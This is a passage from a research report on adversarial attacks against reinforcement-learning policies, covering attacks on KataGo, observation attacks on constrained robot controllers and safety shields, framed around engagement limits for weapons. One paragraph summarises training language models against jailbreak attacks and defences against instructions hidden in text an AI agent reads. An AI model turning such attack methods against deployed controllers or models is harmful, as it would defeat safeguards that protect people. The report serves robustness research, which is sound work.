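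By May 2023, the original ring adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits per move, and 119 of 2,050 when KataGo used no search. The researchers then resumed the adversary's training against the repaired program. In the main result, its win rate rose from zero back to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence. The win rates below are lower because KataGo searched more in those games. A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day.

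| KataGo version | Further training of the adversary | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |

The May 2024 version had received the most training on ring positions, yet its adversary needed the least further training and won the most. The table therefore gives no sign that longer repair made KataGo harder to attack. It also does not show that the repairs made KataGo weaker, because the last two adversaries both started from the one trained against the May 2023 version, and Tseng and colleagues think chance and a slower training schedule explain why the December attack needed more training.

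The gift attack exploited a separate weakness. It won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 visits at which that version becomes superhuman. The repairs probably did not cause the weakness, since KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudge the positions the attack creates. In February 2024 he added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to the training data. By May the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91 per cent to zero over 200 games, and that ring adversary's from 65 per cent to 3 per cent. The 56 per cent in the last row of the table is the win rate of another ring adversary, trained after this repair.

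KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains the pattern in an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Go players judge whether a group of stones is safe partly by its "eyes", the empty points it encloses. A rule of thumb based on the corners around an eye usually shows whether the eye is real, but it fails when a group loops round and connects to itself. Human players can be fooled too, but they grasp the exception after a few examples. A network seems to need examples of each combination of circumstances, and there are too many combinations to supply. Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved".

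### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only the attacks that people have thought of. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process by training KataGo against the ring adversary, training the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeating the cycle nine times. In each round KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the current adversary and the rest against itself, to avoid the forgetting seen in the robot runner.

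With 256 visits of search, KataGo soon beat each adversary it trained against in more than 95 per cent of games, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. It rarely reached 100 per cent, however, even though the adversaries played very poor Go. With very little search, it remained vulnerable to attacks it had already trained on. In the ninth round, at 8 visits, it still lost about a quarter of its games to the adversary it had been training against.

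The researchers then trained a new adversary against the final KataGo. It started from an early, weak version of the original adversary and had no access to the eight intermediate KataGos. It learned another form of the ring attack and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train its victim. The last adversary from the nine rounds, which had used 26 per cent as much computing power as the victim, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

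Extra search weakened some attacks far more than others. The new adversary's win rate fell from 81 per cent at 512 visits to 4 per cent at 4,096, and that of the adversary that opens by passing fell from 91 to 5 per cent. The gift attack also became less effective. But the ninth-round adversary kept winning at high search, although it had never trained against more than 512 visits. The researchers suspect that the starting point and the training schedule matter, but they could not predict which attacks would still work with more search. The repairs helped least when the policy used little or no search, which is the closest comparison for drone policies that act without it.

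The nine rounds also show that a failed attack can be misleading. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversaries did badly against the KataGo versions they had trained to beat, which made those versions look much safer. The ninth adversary later beat all of them. The earlier adversaries had probably become stuck refining a mediocre attack. The original ring adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked, so a tester who had stopped during that time would have concluded that KataGo was secure.

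The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66 per cent of its games against the version that had been through nine rounds of adversarial training. The researchers knowingly accepted some loss of strength when they trained on a much larger share of adversarial games than KataGo's developers did. A developer who repaired a weapon's policy this way would have to repeat both the ordinary performance tests and the security tests.

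### A different kind of network

KataGo's developer had suggested that the ring weakness came from the network's architecture. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. It might have learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails when the group stretches across the board. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might avoid the mistake.

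Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer from scratch on games against itself. It reached roughly top human level at 32,768 visits per move and won two of three games against professionals. The original ring adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. After further training against the new program, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits.

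Convolution therefore cannot be the only cause. The researchers consider self-play the most likely remaining explanation, because a program that plays only copies of itself may have little reason to explore rings. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem. This comparison is also harder to interpret than the others, because the transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days and the adversary for more than four times as many, most of them in its initial training against KataGo.

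### Repairs since 2024

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, presented by Ju, Wu and colleagues in 2025, describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. It has since done better on a narrower test. On 24 recorded games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the mixed network cut the ring adversary's estimated chance of success from 70 per cent to 24 per cent. It was also stronger in ordinary play than a purely convolutional network. But retraining had already stopped fixed attacks on KataGo, and the difficulty began when the adversary trained again. The 24 games don't test the mixed network against a retrained adversary.

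KataGo has changed a great deal. Its training site lists a large new network from April 2026 as its strongest. *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), KataGo's release notes from May, describes experimental support for training transformers. It also lists an option, added in 2025, that makes the program search properly before a pass that would end the game. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo has since released transformer networks that misread complicated fights less often. No public test found so far has matched a newly trained adversary against any of these networks, so the win rates from 2022 to 2024 do not measure how exploitable KataGo is now.

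Other researchers train policies against an opponent from the start instead of repairing them afterwards. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods in which a second learner disturbs the first during training, including one for swarms of robots. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which varies the opponent and the environment together, and MADRID, which searches for situations in which a policy fails without training an adversary. That step took most of the computing time in the nine rounds on KataGo, at 5,114 GPU-days compared with 282 for training the defences. A faster search for weaknesses would let developers repair more of them, though attackers could use it too.

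Retraining has partly succeeded with language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model together, then tested the defender with attacks that adapt to it. Training reduced the success rates of two attacks that write readable prompts from 45 to 7 per cent and from 49 to 10 per cent, and that of a third attack from 62 to 25 per cent. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences against instructions hidden in the text that an AI agent reads. The two strongest defences restrict where the inputs to the agent's tools may come from, and they outperformed defences that try to recognise malicious text. KataGo's passing rule also restricts what the program may do without having to recognise an attack. These systems are very different from weapon controllers, but the results suggest that fixed restrictions have an advantage outside Go as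 well.

Some defences come with proofs. Peng and colleagues cite PATROL, a provable defence against adversarial policies in two-player games, and Jiang and colleagues cite another for reinforcement learning in general. Such guarantees hold only under the conditions the proof assumes. For example, Wang and colleagues note that idealised self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy and exploitability is zero. The proof requires each player to find a true best reply to the other, which training a neural network on Go doesn't achieve, and KataGo's exploitability was close to the maximum. *Position* (2025), a paper on defences with mathematical certificates, argues that these certificates do not yet amount to security.

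### Do repairs raise the cost or move the weakness?

Tseng and colleagues propose several measures of robustness, two of which lead to different conclusions about the repairs. Training-compute robustness is the least computing power needed to train an adversary that wins reliably. Human robustness depends on whether a person of ordinary skill, taking over at a critical moment, would consistently do much better than the machine.

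*Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that new attacks on the defended programs took more computing power than attacks on the undefended KataGo. This extra work would matter more in war than in Go, because an enemy might have to obtain the weapon's software again and repeat it after every update. An attack developed on an older version may fail, since retraining is good at stopping attacks that the developers already know.

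Every defended Go program failed on the second measure. An amateur can see the danger in nearly all of these attacks and avoid it, but after nine rounds of training on rings, KataGo still lost to a slightly different ring. The effort needed to find an attack may also be a poor guide to the effort needed to use it. A human expert reproduced several of the attacks against the repaired programs by hand, so once people understand an attack as a plan, the next attacker can use it without repeating the training that found it.

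Attacks may also be getting easier to find. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) had AI coding agents write attacks and defences for a simulated self-driving car and a simulated humanoid robot over eight generations. Each agent had 40 minutes per session in the driving study and 60 in the humanoid study. Some defences succeeded and others kept failing, and by the fifth and sixth generations the attackers had begun to target the new defences themselves. The study had only one run on each platform, so it can't show which side gains in the long run.

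The repairs probably make attacks harder for an enemy who cannot practise on the current version of a weapon, but they help much less against one who can. Retraining takes little effort once the developers know the attack, but they must first work to discover it themselves or wait for an enemy to use it. Waiting could result in an unlawful strike if the policy controls a weapon, while in Go it results in a lost game.

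Reliability is also a problem, because an engagement limit has to hold every time. After retraining, KataGo seldom won every game against even a familiar adversary, whereas the passing rule stopped early passing completely.

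## Simulations of policies trained to obey safety limits and given false observations

Research on constrained policies measures how often a policy breaks a stated limit. This is closer to the question about weapons than the game experiments, which measured how often a policy lost. A constrained policy learns to earn reward while keeping a separately measured safety cost under a set threshold. In simulation, such policies usually obey their limits until an attacker alters their observations, and some then break the limit for most of a run.

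### Reward, cost and threshold

The pursuit drones described earlier sometimes left their arena even though doing so reduced their reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how such penalties can fail. If a collision carries a 100-point penalty, a policy may still collide when the expected gain elsewhere is larger, or when training has produced a wrong estimate of the rewards that follow.

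A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two aims apart. It adds a second signal to the ordinary learning problem, the cost, which is zero while the policy obeys the limit and positive when it doesn't. For a policy π, let V_r(π) be the expected discounted sum of rewards and V_c(π) the expected discounted sum of costs. Training then looks for

max V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ,

where κ is the threshold. A common family of algorithms subtracts the cost from the reward at a price that changes during training. The price rises while the policy's cost is above κ and falls when it is below, so designers do not have to guess the right penalty in advance.

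V_c is an average over many runs. Suppose each time step over the limit adds 1 to the cost, κ is 5, and there is no discounting. A policy that spends 50 steps over the limit in one run out of ten, and none in the rest, has an average cost of exactly 5, so it meets the constraint. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) contrasts this average constraint with a limit that must hold at every step, and with one that must hold throughout a run with at least a stated probability. Many algorithms that control the average cost do not by themselves guarantee anything about a single run. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the average form is the most common and the every-step form is the strictest.

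Engagement limits are strict, so designers could set κ to zero. Because the cost is never negative, its average can be exactly zero only if there are no violations. But training estimates that average from a finite number of simulated runs, so a policy with no violations in those runs could still violate a limit in rare cases.

### Why the best constrained policy uses up its allowance

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, argued that constrained training tends to produce policies that are easy to push into violating their safety limits. They call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy that obeys the limit. Every tempting policy must therefore violate the limit, since no policy that obeys it can earn more than the best one that does. For example, a car that is rewarded for distance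 and has a speed limit has many tempting policies, all of which involve speeding.

Now suppose the best permitted policy has a cost of 2 when the threshold is 5, and some tempting policy has a cost of 32. A designer could build a third policy that follows the tempting one in a randomly chosen tenth of runs and the other one in the rest. Its average cost is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32 = 5, which the constraint permits, and its average reward is higher than that of the supposedly best policy. This is a contradiction, so the best policy must use its whole allowance:

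V_c(π*) = κ.

The proof assumes that a policy can make a random choice at the start of a run and remember it. Liu and colleagues note that in most environments an ordinary policy can reach the threshold exactly without doing this. The result applies only when breaking the limit increases the policy's reward, but this is probably true for many engagement limits. For example, a weapon trained to destroy as many targets as possible would get more reward if it could also attack outside its area.

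A policy already at its safety limit exceeds it as soon as an error in its observations makes its behavior even slightly less safe. The violation can also be hard to notice. No policy that obeys the limit earns more reward than the best such policy, so if false observations increase that policy's reward, it must be breaking the limit. Someone who monitors only task performance would see normal or better results. Liu and colleagues point out that progress and speed are easy to measure continuously, while a safety signal may not appear until a collision. Operators also tend to set alarms for poor performance, not for suspiciously good performance.

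### Smoothness and the size of the error

Liu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the damage. Let ε be the largest error the attacker can introduce into an observation. Let L measure how abruptly the policy reacts, so that an error of size ε changes the probability of any set of actions by at most Lε. Let C be the highest possible cost of one step, and p the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step, whatever the current state and action. Then the cost under attack is at most

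κ + 2LεC · [1/(1−γ) + 4γLε/(1−γ)²] · [p + γ/(1−γ)],

where γ is the discount factor. Everything after κ is the possible harm from the attack. It disappears if the error is zero or if the policy ignores its observations, and it grows with the product of L and ε. A smooth policy, whose actions change little when its observations change little, can therefore tolerate larger errors.

The bound is too loose to certify a real controller. With the paper's discount factor of 0.995, once the error can shift action probabilities by little more than 0.1 per cent, the bound exceeds the highest cost any policy could incur.

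Smoothness also conflicts with sharp limits, because a policy that should fire on one side of a boundary and hold fire on the other must change its action abruptly there. However well the policy is trained, a small position error near the boundary can reverse its decision.

### Simulated cars and drones

Liu and colleagues tested the argument on simulated robots. On a straight course, the robots earned reward for distance and incurred a cost at each step in which they exceeded a speed limit or crossed a side boundary. On a circular course, they earned reward for following a circle that lay partly outside the permitted zone. The training threshold was 5 in every task. The attacks made small changes to the numbers the policy observed, aiming to raise either its cost or its reward. Their adversarial training exposed the policy to such changes, starting small and increasing them gradually.

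| Robot and course | Training | Reward without attack | Cost without attack | Cost under the worse of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, straight | Ordinary constrained | 561 | 0.16 | 184 |
| Car, straight | Adversarial | 506 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Drone, straight | Ordinary constrained | 346 | 0 | 79 |
| Drone, straight | Adversarial | 263 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Drone, circular | Ordinary constrained | 707 | 4.6 | 24 |
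| Drone, circular | Adversarial | 310 | 0 | 11.2 |

Each figure averages 50 runs for each of five separately trained policies. The adversarially trained policies in the table learned under the cost-raising attack.

The cost counts steps over a limit, not how far over the car went. The car's runs lasted 200 steps, so a cost of 184 means that it broke a limit almost continuously. Its reward, which mostly measures distance covered, rose from 561 to 625, as the theory predicts, so the car was probably driving about a tenth faster than before. The result is best read as persistent but moderate speeding.

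Without an attack, the car's cost was far below the threshold of 5, so it was not on the edge as the proof defines it. It may still have been physically on the edge. A car driving just under the speed limit has almost no cost, but a slightly low speed reading is enough to make it exceed the limit.

Common tests would have missed the problem. An attack that tries to change the policy's actions as much as possible cut the car's reward to 501 but left its cost at 0.04. A car trained with random errors had a cost of 1 when tested with random errors, but about 184 under the targeted attacks. Three other constrained training algorithms were also vulnerable, with costs between 23 and 168 on the same course under the cost-raising attack.

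Adversarial training almost completely protected the car on the straight course but reduced its reward by about 10 per cent. It reduced the drone's reward by 24 per cent on the straight course, where the drone still exceeded the threshold, and by more than half on the circular course.

In theory, a policy that stays safe under the errors that raise its cost most is safe under every error of the same size. In practice, the cost-raising attack used to train the straight-course drone did not find the worst errors. The drone's cost was 3 under that attack but 13.5 under the reward-raising attack.

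### Controllers with hidden internals

Liu and colleagues' attacks required access to the policy and its internal estimates of future reward and cost. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, gave their attacker only 20 recordings of safe runs and a simulator of the same task. The attacker could not inspect the controller's internals or test inputs on it beforehand.

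The false observations caused many violations. At the largest errors tested, the drone's cost on the straight course rose from zero to 256 in runs of at most 300 steps, and the car's rose from 0.1 to 257. Targeted errors raised the cost more than random errors of the same size in 12 of 15 combinations of task and error size. In a separate driving simulation, the controller had a filter on its speed, but the average number of speeding steps still rose from 0.01 to 11.9, while its reward fell by only 4 per cent.

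For the drone, at least, an operator who knew the normal reward might have noticed a drop during the attack. The drone earned 1,137 without an attack, while under attack its reward rose from 829 to 964 as the errors grew.

When Fan and colleagues used recordings of another policy trained for the same task, instead of the policy under attack, the typical damage was about the same. This weakens one of the main obstacles described for the game experiments, that an attacker must practise against its particular victim. But the recordings contain the recorded policy's observations and commands, which an enemy could not get by filming a drone from the ground. The attacker also has to read the victim's observations and replace them at every step, which requires having already broken into the system or its sensors.

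Fan and colleagues repeated the attack on a small, real wheeled robot driving round an indoor track. They had trained its policy with speeding allowed in up to 5 per cent of steps. Without an attack it sped in 4.2 per cent, close to the limit, as the theory would suggest. Under attack it left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 20 unattacked runs from the same sessions and in all 5 runs with random errors. The researchers altered the numbers that the robot's software had computed from the camera image and did not try to deceive the camera itself.

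### Defences disagree across studies

Fan and colleagues also attacked defended policies that Liu and colleagues had released. Some had gone through adversarial training, and others had been trained with an extra penalty for changing their actions in response to small observation errors. The table gives the average cost per run under the recordings-based attack, with errors two to four times as large as those in the original training.

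| Policy | Car, circular | Drone, circular | Drone, straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97 | 43 | 66 |
| Adversarial training, two versions | 65–67 | 29–43 | 108–210 |
| Smoothness training, most effective version | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0 |

The results suggest that adversarial training gave unreliable protection against errors larger than those used in training and against a different attack. On the straight course, the adversarially trained drone did worse than the undefended one, but the undefended drone's cost under the targeted attack probably understates its vulnerability. Random errors of the same size gave it a cost of about 129 in a smaller test, so the targeted attack was weak against it.

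The success of smoothness training should also be treated with caution, because Liu and colleagues had found the opposite. In their tests, the same kind of smoothed policy had a cost of about 91 on the car's circular course, even though the observation errors were smaller. The newer attack may be poor at exploiting smooth policies, or the single released policy that Fan and colleagues tested may have been unusually robust. Smoothing also cut the drone's reward on the straight course to less than half that of the undefended drone.

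More cautious driving also reduced violations. Some car policies trained with another algorithm drove more slowly on the straight course and earned 7 to 15 per cent less reward. They had no violations at the two smaller error sizes, and a cost of 29 to 68 at the largest, compared with 257 for the faster car. This fits the explanation that constrained policies are vulnerable because they operate close to their limits. A weapon with an area limit could similarly stay well inside the boundary, but it would give up some permitted targets.

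*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested policies against observation errors that start small and may grow during a run. Policies trained with Liu and colleagues' method had average penalties for unsafe behavior of 25 and 29 on two tasks with a simulated ball, compared with 9 and 5 under the attack they had trained against. On two car tasks, the gradual errors barely increased the penalties.

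A new training method that estimates the worst future cost reduced the costs on the ball tasks to about 4 and 2, but it did worse than the older method against the older attack on all four tasks. Xu and colleagues report that their method reduced safety costs by up to 190 times compared with a policy trained on random errors. On the same task, its cost was half that of the older adversarial training, 0.18 compared with 0.36.

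### Making a policy do what the attacker wants

An enemy might want a policy to commit one particular violation, such as attacking a specific building. Most defences for ordinary policies aim to preserve reward, but *RAT*, a 2025 paper on attacks that aim to produce a chosen behaviour, argues that reward is often too general to capture safety requirements.

Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, tried to make simulated robot arms do the opposite of what they had learned. The arms' policies had no safety constraints. False observations made an arm trained to open a window close it instead, almost as well as a policy trained for closing. The attack scored 4,036 out of about 4,540 even when the attacker could see only the victim's observations and not its actions. The reverse attack failed. An arm trained to close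 the window scored at most 566 out of about 4,510 for opening it, perhaps because opening it required movements too different from anything the policy normally did. An attacker can bring out some behaviours much more easily than others, and nobody outside a weapon's developers could say in advance which ones.

Adversarial training barely helped in the window-closing case, where the attacker still scored more than 4,000. Developers cannot train a policy to resist an attack whose aim they do not know. Smoothing the policy reduced the attacker's score to about 480.

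Yamabe and colleagues also proved a bound on the attacker's gain, similar to the one for constrained policies. The bound depends on how much false observations can change the policy's actions, and changes early in a run matter most. They therefore applied the smoothing more strongly at the start, which preserved on average 28 per cent more of the arm's normal performance than uniform smoothing. In one drawer task this version gave no protection, while uniform smoothing stopped the attack but left the arm with about half the performance. The method has no certified guarantee. The attack was less effective against policies that observe images.

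### How closely the errors resemble real deception

These attackers usually change each number a policy observes by no more than a small, fixed amount. Liu and colleagues present this as a model of sensor noise and mistakes in perception software. Decoys and spoofed signals can exceed that limit. A false navigation signal can give a position far from the true one, and a successful decoy changes a recogniser's output from "nothing" to "tank". With errors that large, the mathematical bound no longer restricts the number of violations, and the adversarial training described here has not prepared the policy for them.

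In other ways, the simulated attacker is much stronger than a real one. It receives the controller's true observations at every step and adjusts many numbers separately and precisely, which a decoy standing in a field cannot do. A false satellite signal changes the position reading but not the accelerometer readings, so the two may disagree, and software could detect the mismatch. The simulated costs therefore give neither an upper nor a lower limit on what physical deception would achieve. The gradually growing errors that Xu and colleagues studied are perhaps the closest match to a real method, since a spoofer could shift a position reading slowly enough to avoid a sudden jump.

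To reproduce the attack on the wheeled robot physically, an attacker would also have to arrange a scene whose camera image the software would convert into the required numbers. Some of the required combinations of numbers may not correspond to any possible scene.

An enemy who manoeuvres changes the true situation rather than the policy's observations of it. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) analyses this case theoretically, with an adversary whose actions help determine what happens next and who can aim directly at causing violations. It appears to be the first study of constrained learning against such an opponent. There is almost no evidence yet on how often hostile manoeuvres would push a constrained policy over its limit.

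## Proofs and simulations of shields that rely on uncertain perception

Constrained training makes forbidden actions rare, but the policy can still choose them. A shield removes those actions from the policy's options before it acts. Wang and colleagues hand-wrote KataGo's shield against early passing, but researchers usually compute shields from a model of the world and a safety rule, which lets them prove that the shielded system will obey the rule. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reviews the method and its drawbacks. The proofs assume that the model and the rule are correct and that the system identifies its current state correctly, and an opponent can attack each of these assumptions.

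### Building a shield from a model and a rule

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains how to build a shield, using a hot-water tank as an example. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. Building the shield for this tank takes four steps.

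1. The designers write the rule in a formal language. Software turns it into a small state machine that keeps track of what the rule currently requires, such as keeping the valve open for two more seconds.
2. The designers write a coarse model of the world, which lists the water levels that can follow each level and valve setting. It can leave out everything irrelevant to safety, but it must include everything relevant that could happen.
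3. Software combines the state machine and the model into a game. On each turn the environment picks any event the model allows, and the controller responds with an action. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. Software solves the game. It finds the "winning region" W, the set of states from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does.

The shield then allows an action only if every state that could follow it lies in W. For the tank, the valve may not open when the level is above 93 litres, because it must then stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could enter and none flow out. A shield that checked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 95 litres and then be unable to prevent the overflow.

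The proof concerns only the actions that the shield lets through, so it holds for any policy, including one that developers froze after training.

Newer shields handle chance as well. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a tool that computes a risk for every action a in every state s. The risk is the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the system takes a and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows a if

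risk(s, a) ≤ δ,

where δ is a threshold the designers choose. The tool can model opponents as players who always make the worst move for the system. In one simulation, a learner had to cross a grid without being caught by another player. With δ set to zero, the shielded learner soon avoided capture reliably, while the unshielded learner kept getting caught throughout training. The other player only followed a fixed patrol route, but the proof covers every move that the model gives it. Shields therefore offer something that constrained training mostly lacks, a guarantee against hostile manoeuvres. The tool has to list every state of the model individually, which limits it to small problems.

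### How an opponent can void the assumptions

Alshiekh and colleagues' proof assumes that the model of the world's dynamics is correct. If the world does something the model rules out, the proof allows the system to break the rule afterward. The game counts such cases as wins for the controller, since a shield only has to work in worlds that match its model. That is reasonable for a water tank, but an opponent can look for moves that the designers left out. For example, if the model caps the speed of other vehicles at the highest speed seen in trials, the proof no longer applies once a vehicle goes faster.

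Designers can widen the model to cover more possibilities, but doing so has drawbacks. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a shield that accounts for all possible movements of the other agents nearby, and warns that imprecise safety calculations can make a shield too restrictive. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the knowledge of dynamics most shields require is "seldom met in practice". Their shield learns a range for each transition probability from samples and assumes the worst case within those ranges. The guarantee then holds with a stated confidence. However, the samples reflect conditions when the designers collected them, and an opponent may behave differently in battle.

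A shield enforces its rule as written, even if the rule is flawed. For example, a rule that confines attacks to a marked area permits an attack on civilians whom the opponent has moved into that area. The designers could add a condition about civilians, but the system would then have to detect whether any are present. Adding conditions to the rule therefore often shifts the problem to perception.

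The basic shield in Pranger and Könighofer's tool depends on the current state being identified correctly. A translation function converts each observation into a state of the model, and the shield looks up the allowed actions for that state. A false observation makes it look up the actions for the wrong state, so the shield, like any wrapper that relies on a deceived sensor, has no defence against decoys and spoofed signals.

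*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) describes an automated search for small changes to the observed state that would drive simulated controllers into unsafe states. Shielding reduced the number of unsafe states it found by at least 22.93 per cent on every task. Some of the remaining failures may have been unavoidable, since a robot that is already toppling forward will fall whatever the shield does. These shields relied on components trained on earlier attacks, so the experiments don't test shields with a safety proof.

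### Shields that track what might be true

A shield can account for uncertainty by checking each action against several possible states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that tracks every state compatible with the system's past actions and observations. It allows an action only if the system can stay safe afterwards, whichever of those states it is in. The shield doesn't use probabilities, so errors in estimating them don't affect which actions it allows.

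The shield works only if the true state stays on its list of possible states. If an opponent produces a reading that is impossible in the true state according to the model, the shield will delete the true state and protect against the wrong possibilities. The approach also becomes impractical when many states look alike, because the number of possible lists grows exponentially, according to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025). A state with a probability of 0.01 per cent can block an action just as a state with a probability of 49 per cent can.

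*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) keeps the probabilities but expresses them as ranges. It assumes that the designers know the system's dynamics exactly and have a finite set of labelled examples for its perception network. It uses the examples to calculate a range for how often the network gives each possible output in each true state. The shield then tracks the set of beliefs that fit those ranges, where a belief assigns a probability to each state. Computing this set exactly is too slow, so the shield uses a simpler region, called an envelope, that is certain to contain it.

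Their worked example has two states and one action that is safe only in state 1. Before the observation, the probability b₁ of being in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the state doesn't change during the step. The network then gives an output that it produces with a probability w₁ of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1, and w₂ of 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of state 1:

b₁′ = b₁w₁ / [b₁w₁ + (1 − b₁)w₂].

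The lowest value combines the lowest prior, the lowest w₁ and the highest w₂:

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.538.

The highest value combines the opposite extremes:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.871.

The probability of state 1 is now between 0.538 and 0.871. If the shield requires an action to be safe with probability at least 0.6, it blocks this one, because the probability could be as low as 0.538. A shield that treated the midpoint of each range as exact would calculate about 0.73 and allow the action.

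### A guarantee that decays

The guarantee uses two probabilities. The shield's threshold β is the minimum probability that an allowed action is one that a shield with perfect perception would also allow. The second probability, γ, is the minimum chance that the system stays in its safe region after such an action. The chance of staying safe for H steps is then at least

(βγ)^H.

This holds with a chosen confidence that the true error rates of the perception network lie within the estimated ranges.

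If the dynamics are perfect, γ is 1. With a threshold of 0.95, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, and for 100 steps it is below 1 per cent. A 95 per cent guarantee over 20 steps would require a threshold of about 0.997.

The real chance of avoiding failure can be much higher than the guarantee, because the proof assumes the worst at every step. In the taxiing simulation described next, 66 to 73 per cent of runs at this threshold avoided failure. But those results were observed only under the simulated conditions. Anyone who needs a proof that an engagement limit will hold throughout a mission can rely only on the lower, guaranteed probability.

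### Steering an aircraft by camera

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield on a simulated aircraft that must follow the centre line of a taxiway. The model has 15 combinations of position and heading, plus a failure state for leaving the permitted range. The perception errors come from data on a real taxiing network. A learned controller proposes each action, and if the shield blocks it, the system takes a random allowed action instead. If the shield blocks every action, the run ends as "stuck".

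The simulation compared the envelope shield with four alternatives. The single-belief shield uses one best estimate of each error rate instead of a range. The sampling shield tracks 500 sample beliefs instead of the whole envelope. The third shield uses only the latest observation, and the fourth uses Carr and colleagues' list of possible states. The table shows results over 200 runs of 20 steps, with perception errors the researchers tuned to cause failures. For each shield with a threshold, it gives the results at the threshold with the fewest failures.

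| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 27% | 34.5% | 38.5% |
| Sampling | 34.5% | 22% | 43.5% |
| Single-belief | 37.5% | 14% | 48.5% |
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| List of possible states | 3.5% | 96.5% | 0% |

The envelope shield had fewer failures than the single-belief shield, but also fewer safe finishes. Among the runs that did not get stuck, the envelope shield failed 41 per cent of the time and the single-belief shield 44 per cent, so most of the envelope shield's advantage under these errors seems to come from stopping more runs. When the errors were random instead of tuned, the figures were 32 and 42 per cent, which suggests that the envelope shield also chose better actions.

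The size of the difference is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two failure rates in the table overlap slightly, at 21 to 34 and 31 to 45 per cent. A further test varied the width of the estimated ranges. At their best settings, the envelope shield failed in 27 per cent of runs and the single-belief shield in 29.5 per cent. The envelope shield got stuck in 19.5 per cent of those runs and the single-belief shield in 0.5 per cent.

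A failure rate above a quarter is high for a shielded system. Scarbro and Mangal attribute it to the task, in which several positions often remain plausible after a camera reading. A shield can't supply information the sensor didn't capture, though it can keep the controller from being overconfident.

Speed is another obstacle. The envelope shield took about 83 milliseconds per decision on a server processor, while the single-belief shield took about 9 microseconds. The pursuit drones described earlier receive a new command every 20 milliseconds, and modeling their surroundings would take far more than 16 states. On a task with 344 states, the envelope shield was too slow to run.

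### Conformal shields

Conformal prediction makes the perception network return a set of possible states instead of a single best guess, without estimating a separate error rate for each state. Designers use labelled images to adjust the size of these sets until they contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that allows an action only if it is acceptable for every state in the set.

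The chosen probability is reliable only if the labelled images and the images in use are exchangeable, which roughly means that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A moving vehicle breaks this condition even without an adversary, because its actions determine which images it sees next. Scarbro, Imrie and their co-authors proved a safety bound for the whole run, but only for a system that has perfect perception and never gets stuck. They left the proof for imperfect perception to future work.

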